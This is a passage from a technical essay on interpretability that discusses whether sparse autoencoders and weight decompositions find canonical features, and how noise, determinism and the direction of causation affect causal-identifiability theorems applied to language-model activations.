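These examples are hypothetical. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, compared real SAEs with dictionaries of different sizes. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 directions, and also studied two existing SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model.

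To test completeness, they took directions from a larger SAE and added them to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the direction had supplied new information, whereas if it got worse, the smaller SAE already represented that information and the reconstruction now included it twice. They found directions of both kinds. For example, the SAE with 1,536 directions had one for the phrase "make sure", while the SAE with 768 had nothing close to it. On text where this direction was active, the smaller SAE's average error rose by 0.59, against 0.29 for the larger one. The smaller SAE was therefore incomplete, and each increase in size they examined added more new directions.

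One way to test whether an SAE's dictionary directions are atomic is to train a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on them. A meta-SAE trained on 49,152 directions rewrote each one as a sum of about four from a list of 2,304. A direction for Albert Einstein was split into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of the parts, a language model picked the matching whole from five options 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the directions of smaller SAEs trained on the original activations. These results fit the prediction from the colour and shape example that large dictionaries merge features that small ones keep separate.

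The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the listed parts leave out much of the Einstein direction. The meta-SAE is also a sparse dictionary, so there is no more reason to consider its parts atomic than to consider the original directions atomic. Leask and colleagues advise choosing a dictionary size to suit the task and are unsure whether canonical units exist. Their experiments concern the compression definition, which evidently gives different features at different dictionary sizes. The experiments do not show which size, if any, gives the features that later layers use.

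### Different circuits, different bases

Bushnaq argues in *The features a model thinks in do not need to form a basis…* that looking at later layers need not pick out a single correct dictionary. Suppose a language model has a direction for each of 1,000 animals, all in a space of fifty dimensions. Fifty other directions, for attributes such as size and furriness, span the same space. Some circuits (groups of weights that carry out one piece of the computation) read the animal directions to look up facts about elephants or parrots. Others read the attribute directions, perhaps to connect furry animals with allergies. The model may also use the size direction for houses and economies.

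Both sets are features by the use definition, but they do not fit into one dictionary. Suppose there are only two attributes, size and furriness, and "bear" is the direction (0.8, 0.6). The activation for a bear is then (0.8, 0.6). A circuit that reads "bear" gets 1, and a circuit that reads size gets 0.8. We can write the activation as 1 × bear, or as 0.8 × size + 0.6 × furriness. Adding all three terms gives (1.6, 1.2), twice the activation. Halving every coefficient corrects the sum, but the coefficients become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and neither circuit reads any of those values.

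Choosing one dictionary and dropping the other does not help much, because each makes some circuits simple and others unreadable. A circuit that reads size needs a thousand small arrows in a graph with animals as nodes, and a circuit that stores facts about cats needs about fifty in a graph of attributes.

A commenter objected that the attributes are the real units here, since an elephant is just a particular combination of them. The model could not distinguish a small, pink, furry elephant from a rabbit with the same attributes. Bushnaq replied that some combinations are still special because circuits respond specifically to them. If a combination of other things could not be a feature, only individual neurons would qualify.

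Another commenter imagined fine-tuning such a model on the Scrabble scores of animal names. The scores would become a new attribute, so new circuits would respond to a slightly different combination for "elephant" than the old ones. An interpretability tool that labelled both combinations "elephant" would hide the difference. Bushnaq agreed that this is a real risk but said fine-tuning could also shift a separate elephant direction.

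The argument shows that an activation need not be a sum of the features, even if every feature is a single number that a circuit can read off along a direction. It does not show whether real language models work this way, but Bushnaq guesses that they often do. If he is right, an analyst should start from the circuits and infer the features from the directions that each circuit reads and writes.

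### Decomposing the weights

Several groups have tried this. As *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) puts the reasoning, if training writes mechanisms into the weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied the idea to a complete language model, though a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. Their method writes each weight matrix approximately as a sum of simple parts,

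$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad Wh \approx \sum_c (v_c \cdot h)\, u_c .$$

Each part measures how much of the activation $h$ lies along the direction $v_c$ and outputs that amount along $u_c$. Both divisions of the identity matrix at the start of this section have this form, so the method needs further rules to choose between them.

One rule is that each input should need as few parts as possible. Suppose that, on each input, only one of the two numbers entering the identity layer is nonzero. For the input (1, 0), the division into copies needs one part, while the division into average and difference needs both, so the rule selects the copies. If the two numbers were always equal or opposite, the same rule would select average and difference. The weights are identical in both cases, so this method, like an SAE, depends on the data that the analyst supplies. The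 data must also vary in the right way. A reply in the online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* concedes that the method would struggle to separate circuits that are all in use at every position of every text. Similarly, the theorems about latent causes cannot separate causes that always change together.

Another rule is that removing the unneeded parts, in any combination and to any degree, should not change the output. If one part raises an output by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both has no effect, but removing only one changes the output, so both count as needed. Without this rule, the method could create a separate part for each input and produce a lookup table unrelated to the network. During training, an adversarial search looks for the removals that change the output most, and the method adjusts the parts to reduce that change.

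Bushnaq and colleagues allowed the method 38,912 parts. It used about 10,000 of them, and on average 205 at each position in a text. When they varied the limit from half its original size to four times it, the number of parts in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 by a somewhat stricter measure, while two methods that decompose activations filled dictionaries of almost any size. The growth that Leask and colleagues observed is therefore not inevitable. Many of the parts had recognisable functions. One pair made the model attend to the words just before the current one, and it was spread over several attention heads, the units into which engineers divide the layers that move information between words.

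The decomposition is still far from exact. The original model had a prediction error of 2.71. With only the needed parts switched on, the error rose to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Removing supposedly unneeded parts could also change the predictions substantially. When a search looked for the most harmful removals, the divergence between the original and altered predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320 steps, where 0 means identical predictions. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that perfect robustness is too much to ask, because an adversary can exploit random interference from circuits that hardly matter, but they expect that a better decomposition could withstand much more.

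In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested the approach from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* on one weight matrix of Qwen-3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters. Their results contradicted the announcement of that paper, which called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". They showed a language model four texts that activated a part and one that did not belong, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing, and 57% of the time when they used their own method.

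The method of Cao and colleagues ties each part of the weights to an activation feature. The same sparse code has to reconstruct the activations and determine which parts are switched on. They argue that weights alone allow too many decompositions and that activations supply the missing constraint. But using activations this way reintroduces the compression definition, and with it the risk of picking up structure that the network does not use. They also left out the rule about removing parts in any combination, because it had mixed or harmful effects in their tests. The odd-one-out score does not show that the network uses the parts, because the unused directions in the $x^2$ example could look meaningful too. Their editing test is better evidence. When they deleted the parts most closely linked to a chosen activation feature in Qwen, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature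 as after deleting random parts. For the method of Bushnaq and colleagues, the figure was 0.9. But the chosen features were SAE directions, so the test shows control over activation features, which may not be the features that later layers use.

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) provides a more direct test. Its method decomposes only the weights that matter for chosen inputs and leaves the rest in one large remainder. Python programmers habitually write "import numpy as np" and "import pandas as pd", and a twelve-layer model had learned both endings. Vigouroux and Sharkey found 248 parts involved in producing these endings. They took two pairs of parts, each with one part specific to numpy and one to pandas, and swapped the directions the parts write to without changing the directions they read. The edited model completed "import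 numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions on most other text hardly changed.

The method had not trained the parts to survive such a swap, so the swap's success is good evidence that the model uses them. Vigouroux and Sharkey tried only these two pairs, which they had picked in advance as promising, and they note that short memorised phrases are an easy target. If a model has redundant mechanisms for a task, the method might also recover only some of them.

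Even a perfect edit would not show that this is the only way to divide the weights. Bushnaq and colleagues found only modest agreement between decompositions that started from different random seeds, and they suspect that many decompositions may be equally good and equally faithful to the computation. That would not make the features arbitrary. In the lamp example, the reflectances were identifiable only up to a common scale, which was enough to say which surface was darker. But there we knew exactly how the remaining answers differed, whereas with the weight methods we do not yet know how far two equally good decompositions of a network can differ, or which conclusions would hold in all of them.

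## Noise in the theorems and its absence in a network

A researcher could try to apply the theorems about latent causes to a network's activations without using its weights. Several of those theorems rely on exogenous noise, and a deterministic network adds none. Whether this matters depends on the kind of randomness a proof uses and what the researcher wants to recover.

### Where randomness can enter

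Measurement noise enters when someone records the data. A thermometer that reads half a degree too high doesn't change the temperature of the room or affect anything else in the house. A generative model adds this noise at the end, as in $x = g(c) + n$.

Exogenous noise, the random term in each structural equation, is part of the process that generates the data. The definition in *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) requires the noise terms of different variables to be jointly independent. For example, a draught that cools a room is exogenous noise. The thermostat reacts to it, so the draught also affects the heating and the gas bill.

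Finally, the inputs vary, because different photographs show different scenes. In a deterministic network, this is the only source of randomness. When a language model writes text by sampling, each step adds one random token (a word or word fragment), which the network then processes as further input.

Random inputs are enough for some theorems. Suppose a network layer multiplies the recordings of the two voices from the ICA example, $x = Ac$, by a matrix $W$. The activations are $h = WAc$, another linear mixture of the same voices. If $WA$ is invertible, linear ICA works on the activations as it does on the recordings. More generally, a layer $f$ turns the model $x = g(c)$ into $h = f(g(c))$, and a theorem that covers the combined function applies to $h$. The main condition, discussed in the next section, is that the layer must not map inputs with different causes to the same activations.

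But ICA would recover the same voices for every invertible $W$, so its answer contains no information about what this layer computes. To learn how computed features depend on each other, a researcher needs a structural equation for each feature. Those equations include noise terms, which the network lacks.

### A chain with and without noise

Suppose $X$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $Z$, with $Y = 2X$ and $Z = 3Y$. If $X$ has variance 1, the covariance matrix of the three variables is

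$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 6 \\ 2 & 4 & 12 \\ 6 & 12 & 36 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Every row is a multiple of (1, 2, 6), so the matrix has rank one and all the data points lie on one line. The chain $X \to Z \to Y$ fits just as well, with $Z = 6X$ and $Y = Z/3$. So does the fork $Y \leftarrow X \to Z$, with $Y = 2X$ and $Z = 6X$. The three graphs produce identical data for any distribution of $X$, so neither a larger sample nor a non-Gaussian $X$ would distinguish them.

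Now add independent noise of variance 1 to $Y$ and to $Z$. The matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 6 \\ 2 & 5 & 15 \\ 6 & 15 & 46 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Each graph implies that one pair of variables is unrelated once we hold the third fixed. In linear models, we can check this with the formula

$$\mathrm{cov}(A,B \mid C) = \mathrm{cov}(A,B) - \frac{\mathrm{cov}(A,C)\,\mathrm{cov}(B,C)}{\mathrm{var}(C)}.$$

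| Graph | Quantity that must be zero | Value in the noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| $X \to Y \to Z$ | $\mathrm{cov}(X,Z \mid Y)$ | 6 − 2 × 15/5 = 0 |
| $X \to Z \to Y$ | $\mathrm{cov}(X,Y \mid Z)$ | 2 − 6 × 15/46 ≈ 0.04 |
| $Y \leftarrow X \to Z$ | $\mathrm{cov}(Y,Z \mid X)$ | 15 − 2 × 6/1 = 3 |

Only the true graph passes, because the noise moves $Y$ while $X$ stays fixed, which lets the analyst see $Z$ follow $Y$. The reversed chain $Z \to Y \to X$ and the fork $X \leftarrow Y \to Z$ also imply the zero in the first row, so some ambiguity remains. *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations* (Yang, Ghassami and colleagues, 2021) reviews extra assumptions that resolve such cases, including non-Gaussian noise and equal noise variances.

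In principle, a trace of exogenous noise is enough. If both noise terms have variance $\sigma^2$, then $\mathrm{cov}(Y,Z \mid X)$ is $3\sigma^2$, which shrinks with the noise, but the corresponding correlation is $3/\sqrt{10}$, or about 0.95, for every $\sigma$ above zero. At exactly zero the correlation becomes 0/0, so the evidence disappears abruptly.

Measurement noise has the opposite effect. Suppose the exogenous noise is tiny and the analyst records $Y$ with a measurement error of the same variance. The correlation between $X$ and $Z$ given the recorded $Y$ should be zero, but it is about 0.67, as is the correlation between the recorded $Y$ and $Z$ given $X$. These two correlations therefore count equally against the true chain and the fork.

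### Why determinism breaks faithfulness

Methods that infer graphs from independences use a rule called d-separation. Two variables are independent given a set of known variables if that set blocks every path between them. A known variable blocks a path that runs through it, unless two arrows of the path point into it. In that case, the variable blocks the path unless it or one of its effects is known. Faithfulness is the converse assumption that every independence in the data comes from blocked paths.

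*Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (Günther, Ninad and Runge, 2023) describes what goes wrong in a chain $X \to Y \to Z$ where $Y = f(X)$ and only $Z$ has noise. Once we know $X$, we also know $Y$, so $Y$ and $Z$ are independent given $X$. But an arrow runs directly from $Y$ to $Z$, and nothing can block it. The PC algorithm, a standard method, starts by linking every pair of variables and deletes a link when it finds an independence. It correctly deletes the link between $X$ and $Z$, which are independent given $Y$. But it also wrongly deletes the link between $Y$ and $Z$, so $Z$ is linked to neither of the variables that predict it.

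A better algorithm could not find a faithful graph, because none exists. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a variable $Y$ that is the average of several others, $X$. For example, the energies of a gas's particles ($X$) determine its temperature ($Y$). A third variable $Z$ depends on both, but is independent of $X$ given $Y$, and of $Y$ given $X$. In a faithful graph, $Y$ would therefore block all paths from $X$ to $Z$, and $X$ would block all paths from $Y$ to $Z$. But in any graph where both hold, $Z$ has no open path to either, so $Z$ would be independent of both.

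Dong and colleagues defended faithfulness by noting that randomly drawn coefficients almost never cancel exactly. That defence fails here because the extra independence appears for every function $f$. *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists deterministic relations as a separate violation of faithfulness, alongside cancelling paths.

One repair is D-separation, with a capital D, which treats a variable as known if the known variables determine it. Given $X$, $Y is therefore also known, so D-separation predicts the extra independence in the chain. It still misses other independences. Suppose a network computes the brightness of a photograph and the number of people in it, and the two are independent across the dataset. The photograph determines both, so the graph is a fork with the photograph in the middle. No variable is known, so the path is not blocked,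 and D-separation does not predict the independence.

Garrabrant and colleagues replace the graph with a list of independent background variables. Each variable has a history, roughly the set of background variables it depends on, and two variables are structurally independent if their histories do not overlap. In the example, brightness might depend on the lamp, and the count might depend on who was in the room. They prove that structural independence holds exactly when the variables are independent under every distribution in which the background variables are independent. They mention interpretability as a possible application but do not develop it.

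In a network the problem is extreme because the input determines every activation. Given the full input, each activation is a constant, and constants are independent of each other. Running the PC algorithm on the input and the network's features could therefore delete every link between features, however the network was wired.

### What can still be identified

Deterministic relations do not make causal structure unrecoverable in general. Most theorems for linear models give each variable a noise source of its own. Yang and colleagues weaken this, and require only that an effect contain at least one source that its direct cause lacks. Suppose there are three independent sources, with

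$$x_1 = s_1 + s_2, \qquad x_2 = s_1 + s_3, \qquad x_3 = 2x_1 + x_2 = 3s_1 + 2s_2 + s_3 .$$

The third variable has no noise of its own, and the first two determine it completely. If the sources are non-Gaussian, ICA can recover the coefficients on the right. The source $s_2$ enters $x_1$ with coefficient 1 and $x_3$ with coefficient 2, so the effect of $x_1$ on $x_3$ is 2. By the same reasoning with $s_3$, the effect of $x_2$ is 1. These effects add up to the coefficient 3 on $s_1$, so no source needs to affect $x_3$ directly. The sources could instead all affect $x_3$ directly, but only if their coefficients happened to match this combination exactly. A version of faithfulness rules out such coincidences.

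Yang and colleagues prove that two conditions are necessary and sufficient for a unique answer in their class of models. The *unique components condition* restricts which sources may reach a variable both directly and through its possible causes. If $s_2$ also fed $x_3$ directly, so that $x_3 = 2x_1 + x_2 + s_2$, then $x_3 = 3x_1 + x_2 - s_1$ would fit equally well. Language models have such bypasses by design, because each layer adds its result to its input instead of replacing it.

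The *marriage condition* requires any group of possible causes to contain at least as many sources as it has members. The animal example from the previous section violates it. "Bear" is 0.8 × size + 0.6 × furriness, so the group made up of "bear", size and furriness has three members but contains only two sources. No observational data can show whether a later quantity depends on "bear" or on the matching combination of size and furriness. The same problem arises whenever researchers linearly read more features from an activation than it has dimensions.

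The theorem does not cover the noiseless chain $Y = 2X$, $Z = 3Y$, because all three variables contain the same single source. Yang and colleagues note that when two variables have a deterministic linear relationship, we cannot tell from observations which one causes the other.

Nonlinear pairs are sometimes easier. Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *Inferring deterministic causal relations*, assume that the distribution of the cause is unrelated to the function that turns it into the effect. Suppose $X$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and $Y = X^2$. The density of $X$ is flat, so it is unrelated to the slope of the square function. In the other direction, $X = \sqrt{Y}$, and the density of $Y$ and the slope of the square root are both $1/(2\sqrt{y})$. If $Y$ were the cause, its values would be concentrated exactly where the function is steepest, which would be a strange coincidence,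 so the rule selects $X$ as the cause.

This reasoning is risky for a trained network, because training adapts the network's functions to its data. Suppose a layer learned to replace each value with its percentile. The slope of that function equals the density of its input, and its output is uniform. We would then conclude from the rule that the output caused the input.

Other positive results also rely on assumptions about how the functions were produced or what the analyst already knows. *Entropic Causal Inference* (2025) shows how to recover some graphs in which every variable except the source is deterministic, if each function was drawn at random, but trained weights are not drawn at random. *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations*, by Li, Dai and colleagues, finds that scoring whole graphs by how well they fit can succeed where independence tests fail, under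 mild assumptions. But a score based on fit could not choose between the three explanations of the noiseless chain, since each fits perfectly with two arrows. *Identifying Causal Effects Under Functional Dependencies* (Chen and Darwiche, 2024) shows that if an analyst knows the graph, also knowing that some variables are functions of their parents can make more causal effects identifiable. In a network, we know the graph of layers and neurons but not the graph of concepts.

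### A model with independent noise for every concept

Song, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation*, propose a graph of concepts for language models and offer a guarantee that their method recovers it. They model the activation $x_t$ at token $t$ as a linear function of hidden concepts $z_t$, and give each concept a structural equation:

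$$x_t = g(z_t), \qquad z_{t,i} = \sum_{\tau > 0} \sum_j B_{i,j,\tau}\, z_{t-\tau,j} + \sum_j M_{i,j}\, z_{t,j} + \epsilon_{t,i} .$$

The coefficients $B$ describe how concepts at earlier tokens influence concepts at later tokens, and $M$ describes influences between concepts at the same token. The noise terms $\epsilon_{t,i}$ are independent across concepts and across time.

The guarantee adapts an earlier nonlinear theorem and rests on four assumptions:

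- **Smooth, positive density.** Given the concepts two steps before the middle token, the concepts at three consecutive tokens have a smooth density that is positive everywhere.
- **Sufficient variability.** Changes in the earlier concepts alter this density in enough different ways, as the auxiliary variable $u$ did in the theorem of Khemakhem and colleagues.
- **Sparsity.** In the graph of dependences, no concept has a neighbour that is also connected to all of its other neighbours.
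- **Non-identical parents.** Two connected concepts at the same token do not have the same set of causes at earlier tokens.

Under the first three assumptions, a model that matches the data with the fewest possible connections recovers the concepts up to order and scale. Adding the fourth assumption also determines the causal graph. Song and colleagues write that the theorem "validates" the belief that concepts in language models have sparse relations, but it cannot do this because it assumes sparsity.

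To fit the model, they train a variant of the SAE with two extra penalties, one on the absolute size of the estimated noise and one on large coefficients in $B$ and $M$. The first corresponds to assuming independent noise with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. They avoid Gaussian noise for the same reason as in ICA.

On synthetic data with three concepts, the method closely recovered the concepts and both coefficient matrices. With 128 to 1,024 dimensions and 50 million samples, the average correlation between true and recovered concepts stayed around 0.9, while a nonlinear competitor ran out of memory above 200 dimensions. The method can therefore estimate the model when the data follow it. But Song and colleagues generated the data with independent noise for every concept, so these experiments cannot show whether a network's activations have such noise.

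The synthetic data do not satisfy the theorem's assumptions. The Laplace density has a corner at zero, so it is not smooth. Away from zero, its logarithm is linear, so the second and third derivatives are zero and the variability condition, which compares such derivatives, fails too. The method probably succeeded anyway because the mixing was linear and the noise non-Gaussian, which is the setting where ICA works.

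Song and colleagues tested the method on real activations from Pythia-160M, a small language model, using 50 million tokens of the Pile. The method linked a concept for "appeals" to a later one for "affirmed" in legal texts, and nationality adjectives to the nouns that follow them. To measure how far the coefficient for an expected relation stood out, they divided it by the standard deviation of all the coefficients. For legal text the ratio was 19.95, compared with 0.54 for a regression fitted to the features of an ordinary SAE. For emails the ratios were 2.66 and 0.74. Part of this gap may come from the penalty on coefficients, which pushes most of them towards zero and so shrinks the standard deviation.

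They also ran SAEBench, a collection of tests for SAEs:

| Model | Reconstruction error (lower is better) | Accuracy in predicting known concepts from few features | Absorption (lower is better) | Score for automatic descriptions of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE with ReLU | 0.0110 | 0.6555 | 0.0141 | 0.6791 |
| SAE with TopK | 0.0097 | 0.7141 | 0.0280 | 0.6822 |
| Song and colleagues | 0.0108 | 0.6736 | 0.0139 | 0.6883 |

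ReLU and TopK are two ways of making most coefficients zero. Absorption occurs when a specific feature takes over cases that a general one should cover. The new method performs about as well as the others, as Song and colleagues expected, since these tests do not measure relations between concepts. However, their appendix reports the same four figures for a simplified version, without influences between tokens, on the larger model Gemma 2 2B, so the benchmark does not seem to have tested the full model.

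The real experiments also fit the theory poorly because invertibility and positive density cannot both hold when there are more concepts than dimensions. Most of the examples use 3,072 concepts for activations with 768 dimensions, and a linear function from 3,072 dimensions to 768 must send many different inputs to the same output. Song and colleagues argue that the function is still invertible in effect if only a few concepts are active at once. But then most concepts are exactly zero at any given token, so the concepts cannot have a density that is positive everywhere.

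### How much noise one token can supply

No experiment is needed to test whether the noise is independent. The derivation below is new and does not come from Song and colleagues or another cited work.

Suppose the vocabulary $V$ has 50,000 tokens. If the text so far is fixed, the next activation depends only on the next token, so it can take at most 50,000 values. A distribution on finitely many points has no density. If the text isn't fixed, the activation still has finitely many possible values, because a language model accepts texts only up to some maximum length.

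One could accept this and still defend the model. There are so many possible texts that a smooth density might approximate the distribution of their activations. Linear ICA also works for the uniform distribution on a square, so a conclusion can hold even when the density is not positive everywhere.

Independence is harder to give up. Rearranging the structural equation gives the noise as a function of the current and earlier activations. With the text so far fixed, the noise therefore depends only on the next token. We can measure how much it varies by its entropy $H$, the average information in bits needed to specify it (a fair coin toss has one bit). If the noise is independent of the past and its terms are independent of each other, then

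$$\sum_i H(\epsilon_{t,i}) = H(\epsilon_t) = H(\epsilon_t \mid v_{<t}) \le H(v_t \mid v_{<t}) \le \log_2 |V| \approx 15.6,$$

where $v_t$ is the next token and $v_{<t}$ is the text so far. The first equality holds because the entropies of independent terms add up, and the second because knowing the past says nothing about independent noise. (The model refers to past activations, not past text, but these activations nearly always determine the text, as the next section explains.)

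The 15.6 bits are split among the noise terms of all 3,072 concepts, so each term gets 0.005 bits on average. That is roughly the entropy of a switch that turns on at random about once in 2,500 tokens.

Even such rare switches would not work, because if the noise terms are independent, every combination of their values has some chance of occurring and needs its own token. Two independent coin tosses require four tokens, and a third toss would raise that to eight. Sixteen independent terms with two values each have 65,536 combinations, more than the vocabulary can encode. At most 15 noise terms can therefore vary, and the other 3,057 would have to be constant. The concepts with constant noise terms would be exact functions of earlier concepts and of other concepts at the same token.

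Real text lowers the limit further. If the noise is independent of the past, it has the same distribution after every text, so the most predictable text sets the limit for all of them. Suppose that after "Once upon a" the next token is "time" with probability 99%. The next token then has an entropy of at most 0.24 bits, so the noise must have an entropy of at most 0.24 bits after every text.

### Can the model still be a useful approximation?

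Song and colleagues acknowledge that language models are nonlinear and defend linear equations as a tractable starting point. Their model can still be useful even though the calculation rules out an exact match.

Noise in a causal model often stands for variation that the modeller left out. We treat a coin toss as random, for example, even though the throw determines the result. Song and colleagues' main experiments include only the previous 20 tokens, so in a text of 1,000 tokens the noise could reflect the other 980, which could supply more than 15,000 bits. The limit of 15.6 bits would not apply, because it assumed noise independent of the entire past. But the older text keeps influencing later activations, so the noise at one token would resemble the noise at the next, contrary to the model's assumption.

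Leaving out nonlinear effects causes a similar problem. If one concept responds to the square of some quantity and another to its absolute value, a linear model leaves residuals that rise and fall together. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (Ninad, Wahl and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in climate data, where unmodelled fast processes can make the noise at different points of an ocean highly dependent. The paper recommends treating all the points as a single vector and looking for causal relations between vectors. Near-deterministic relations inside a vector then no longer interfere. An analyst could treat groups of features in a network the same way, but would have to give up separating the concepts within a group.

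Whether the leftover variation is close enough to independent is partly an empirical question. Song and colleagues report an "independence loss" that fell from 4.38 to 0.14 when they raised the weight of the noise penalty from 0 to 0.1. But this loss is only the average absolute size of the estimated noise. Two noise terms that are always equal have the same average size as two independent terms with the same distribution, so a low value does not show independence. Testing the estimated noise for dependence between concepts and between neighbouring tokens would be a much better check.

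Even if the noise were nearly independent, the theorem would not bound how far the recovered concepts are from the true ones, because its guarantee covers only exact matches. The chain example suggests caution, because when exogenous noise was tiny, an equally tiny measurement error left no reason to prefer the true chain to the fork. The reconstruction error of an SAE acts much like measurement error, and nobody has shown that it is small compared with whatever corresponds to exogenous noise in a network. However, a violated assumption does not always prevent recovery, since the method recovered the synthetic concepts when two of the theorem's assumptions failed.

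The most promising reply is that interventions can replace the noise. In the proofs, noise lets a variable change while its causes stay fixed, and an analyst with access to a network can make that change directly. In the noiseless chain, two interventions distinguish three graphs that no amount of passive observation could. Suppose $X$ is 1 and the analyst sets $Y$ to 5. If the graph is $X \to Y \to Z$, $Z$ changes from 6 to 15. If it is $X \to Z \to Y$ or the fork, $Z$ stays at 6. Setting $Z$ to 12 instead separates those two, since $Y$ becomes 4 in $X \to Z \to Y$ and stays at 2 in the fork.

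However, the right intervention depends on the question. Theorems that use interventions to recover latent causes typically assume that each intervention acts on a latent cause, as when a photographer changes the lamp but nothing else in the room. Editing an activation changes a direction in the network, which may not correspond to any single cause of the data. Rewriting a text so that only its sentiment changes is closer to what the theorems require, but because this changes the input, many features may respond at once. Editing activations is the better way to find out which of those features the later layers use.

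## Direction of causation, invertibility and hierarchy

A photograph shows a cat because there was a cat in front of the camera. Most latent hierarchies follow this order, with the abstract variable "cat" producing ears and whiskers, which produce pixels. An image classifier computes in the opposite order, from pixels to edges to ears to "cat".

The mismatch in direction does not stop a network from recovering a latent cause. In ICA, for example, the unmixing matrix computes the voices from the recordings, even though the voices caused the recordings. Direction matters when a researcher wants to know how the recovered variables depend on each other, or when a proof relies on independences that hold in only one direction.

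### When reversing the arrows is harmless

Reversing the arrows turns common causes into common effects, and this changes which variables are independent. If "cat" causes ears and a tail, the ears and tail are independent once we know whether there is a cat. If ears and a tail instead cause "cat", knowing whether there is a cat makes them dependent.

*Inversion of Bayesian Networks* (van Oostrum, van Hintum and Ay, 2022) illustrates common effects with an example in which flu causes congestion and muscle pain, while hay fever causes only congestion. Suppose that each disease independently affects 10% of people, that either one always causes congestion, and that muscle pain occurs in 80% of flu cases and never otherwise. Among congested people, 53% have hay fever. If a congested person also has muscle pain, the probability of hay fever falls to 10%, because flu already explains the congestion.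 Without muscle pain, it rises to 84%. Reversing all three arrows, so that they run from symptoms to diseases, gives a graph that falsely implies that muscle pain carries no information about hay fever given congestion. Adding an arrow from muscle pain to hay fever, or between the two diseases, removes this false implication.

Van Oostrum and colleagues prove that a graph with every arrow reversed can represent all the distributions of the original if and only if, for each variable, an arrow joins every pair of its parents and every pair of its children. The chain $X \to Y \to Z$ meets this condition because no variable in it has two parents or two children. This is why the noisy data in the previous section fitted the chain and its reverse equally well. Most hierarchies do not meet it, because a variable such as "cat" has many children and few of them are joined by arrows.

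The same problem arises in systems that train one network to generate data and another to infer the hidden variables. Webb, Goliński and colleagues (2017) point out in *Faithful Inversion of Generative Models for Effective Amortized Inference* that an inference network built by only reversing the generative model's arrows can be unable to represent the correct distribution over the hidden variables, however large the network is. Their algorithm adds the missing arrows and no unnecessary ones.

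The ear and tail features in a classifier need not be independent overall, even though its wiring looks like a graph of common effects. Both features are functions of the pixels, and the pixels of a photograph are already correlated in the input. Independence tests on activations therefore partly measure the structure of photographs, regardless of the direction of the network's arrows.

### Wholes as effects of their parts

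In *Beyond the Black Box*, Kong and colleagues avoid the mismatch by drawing the arrows of the data themselves from parts to wholes. Their hierarchical selection model makes each level of concepts a function of the more concrete level below it,

$$V_l = g_l(V_{l+1}),$$

where level 0 is the text that describes an image and the last level is the image itself. "Selection" is a term from statistics for a sample that includes only cases meeting some criterion. Wheels, frames and handlebars could lie about in any arrangement, but photographs of bicycles contain only arrangements that form a bicycle. Once we know that the whole is a bicycle, the position of one wheel therefore carries information about the position of the other. A common-cause model would need extra arrows between the parts to express this, and Kong and colleagues prefer the graph with fewer arrows.

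An image is generated by sampling down the hierarchy, first a text, then abstract concepts given the text, then more concrete concepts given those, and finally pixels. The theorem concerns this sampling process. Most of its assumptions appeared earlier: faithfulness, smooth densities, a graph sparse enough to tell parent concepts apart, and informativeness, which means that a smooth function with a smooth inverse maps the concepts and exogenous variables at each level to the image. The remaining assumption, on variation, is that for a concept with $n$ parents, at any fixed setting of those parents, $n+1$ values of the concept change the parents' density in linearly independent ways.

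If a rival model satisfies informativeness and smoothness, gives no concept more parents than the true model does, and produces the same distribution of images, then its concepts match the true ones component by component, up to order and an invertible change of scale.

The proof uses the text as the auxiliary variable $u$ from nonlinear ICA. Suppose the word "cat" constrains whiskers and fur, while "coat" constrains fur and buttons. Variation in each word identifies its two concepts as a group, and fur is the overlap between the two groups. After identifying every concept at one level this way, the proof uses those concepts as the auxiliary variables for the next level down.

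However, the variation condition conflicts with the selection equation. Suppose a whole is the average brightness of two parts, whose values are 0.2 and 0.6. The selection function then gives exactly 0.4. But the condition compares $\log p(\text{parts} \mid \text{whole})$ for several values of the whole while the parts stay fixed. If the whole is 0.5, parts of 0.2 and 0.6 are impossible, so their density is zero and has no logarithm. The theorem therefore requires some randomness in selection, so that the same parts can occur with more than one whole. Adding a noise term to the equation would fix this, but the model would then no longer resemble a network, whose abstract features are exact functions of concrete ones.

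A later theorem keeps the exact functions and drops the densities instead. In *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) model a written solution to a problem as the result of discrete hidden choices, such as whether to begin solving $2(x+3)=14$ by dividing or expanding the bracket. Each choice must have some piece of text that reflects only that choice and has more possible forms than the choice has options. Suppose there are three forms and two options. Holding fixed the other text that bears directly on the choice, we can tabulate how often each form occurs with each version of the rest of the solution. The table has three rows, but they are mixtures of only two patterns, so we can infer a hidden variable with two states. (The zero determinant in the example with four children worked in a similar way.) Deterministic selection is therefore compatible with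 identifiability when the variables are discrete. But this theorem starts from the distribution of written solutions and does not involve activations.

### The same conclusion with the arrows reversed

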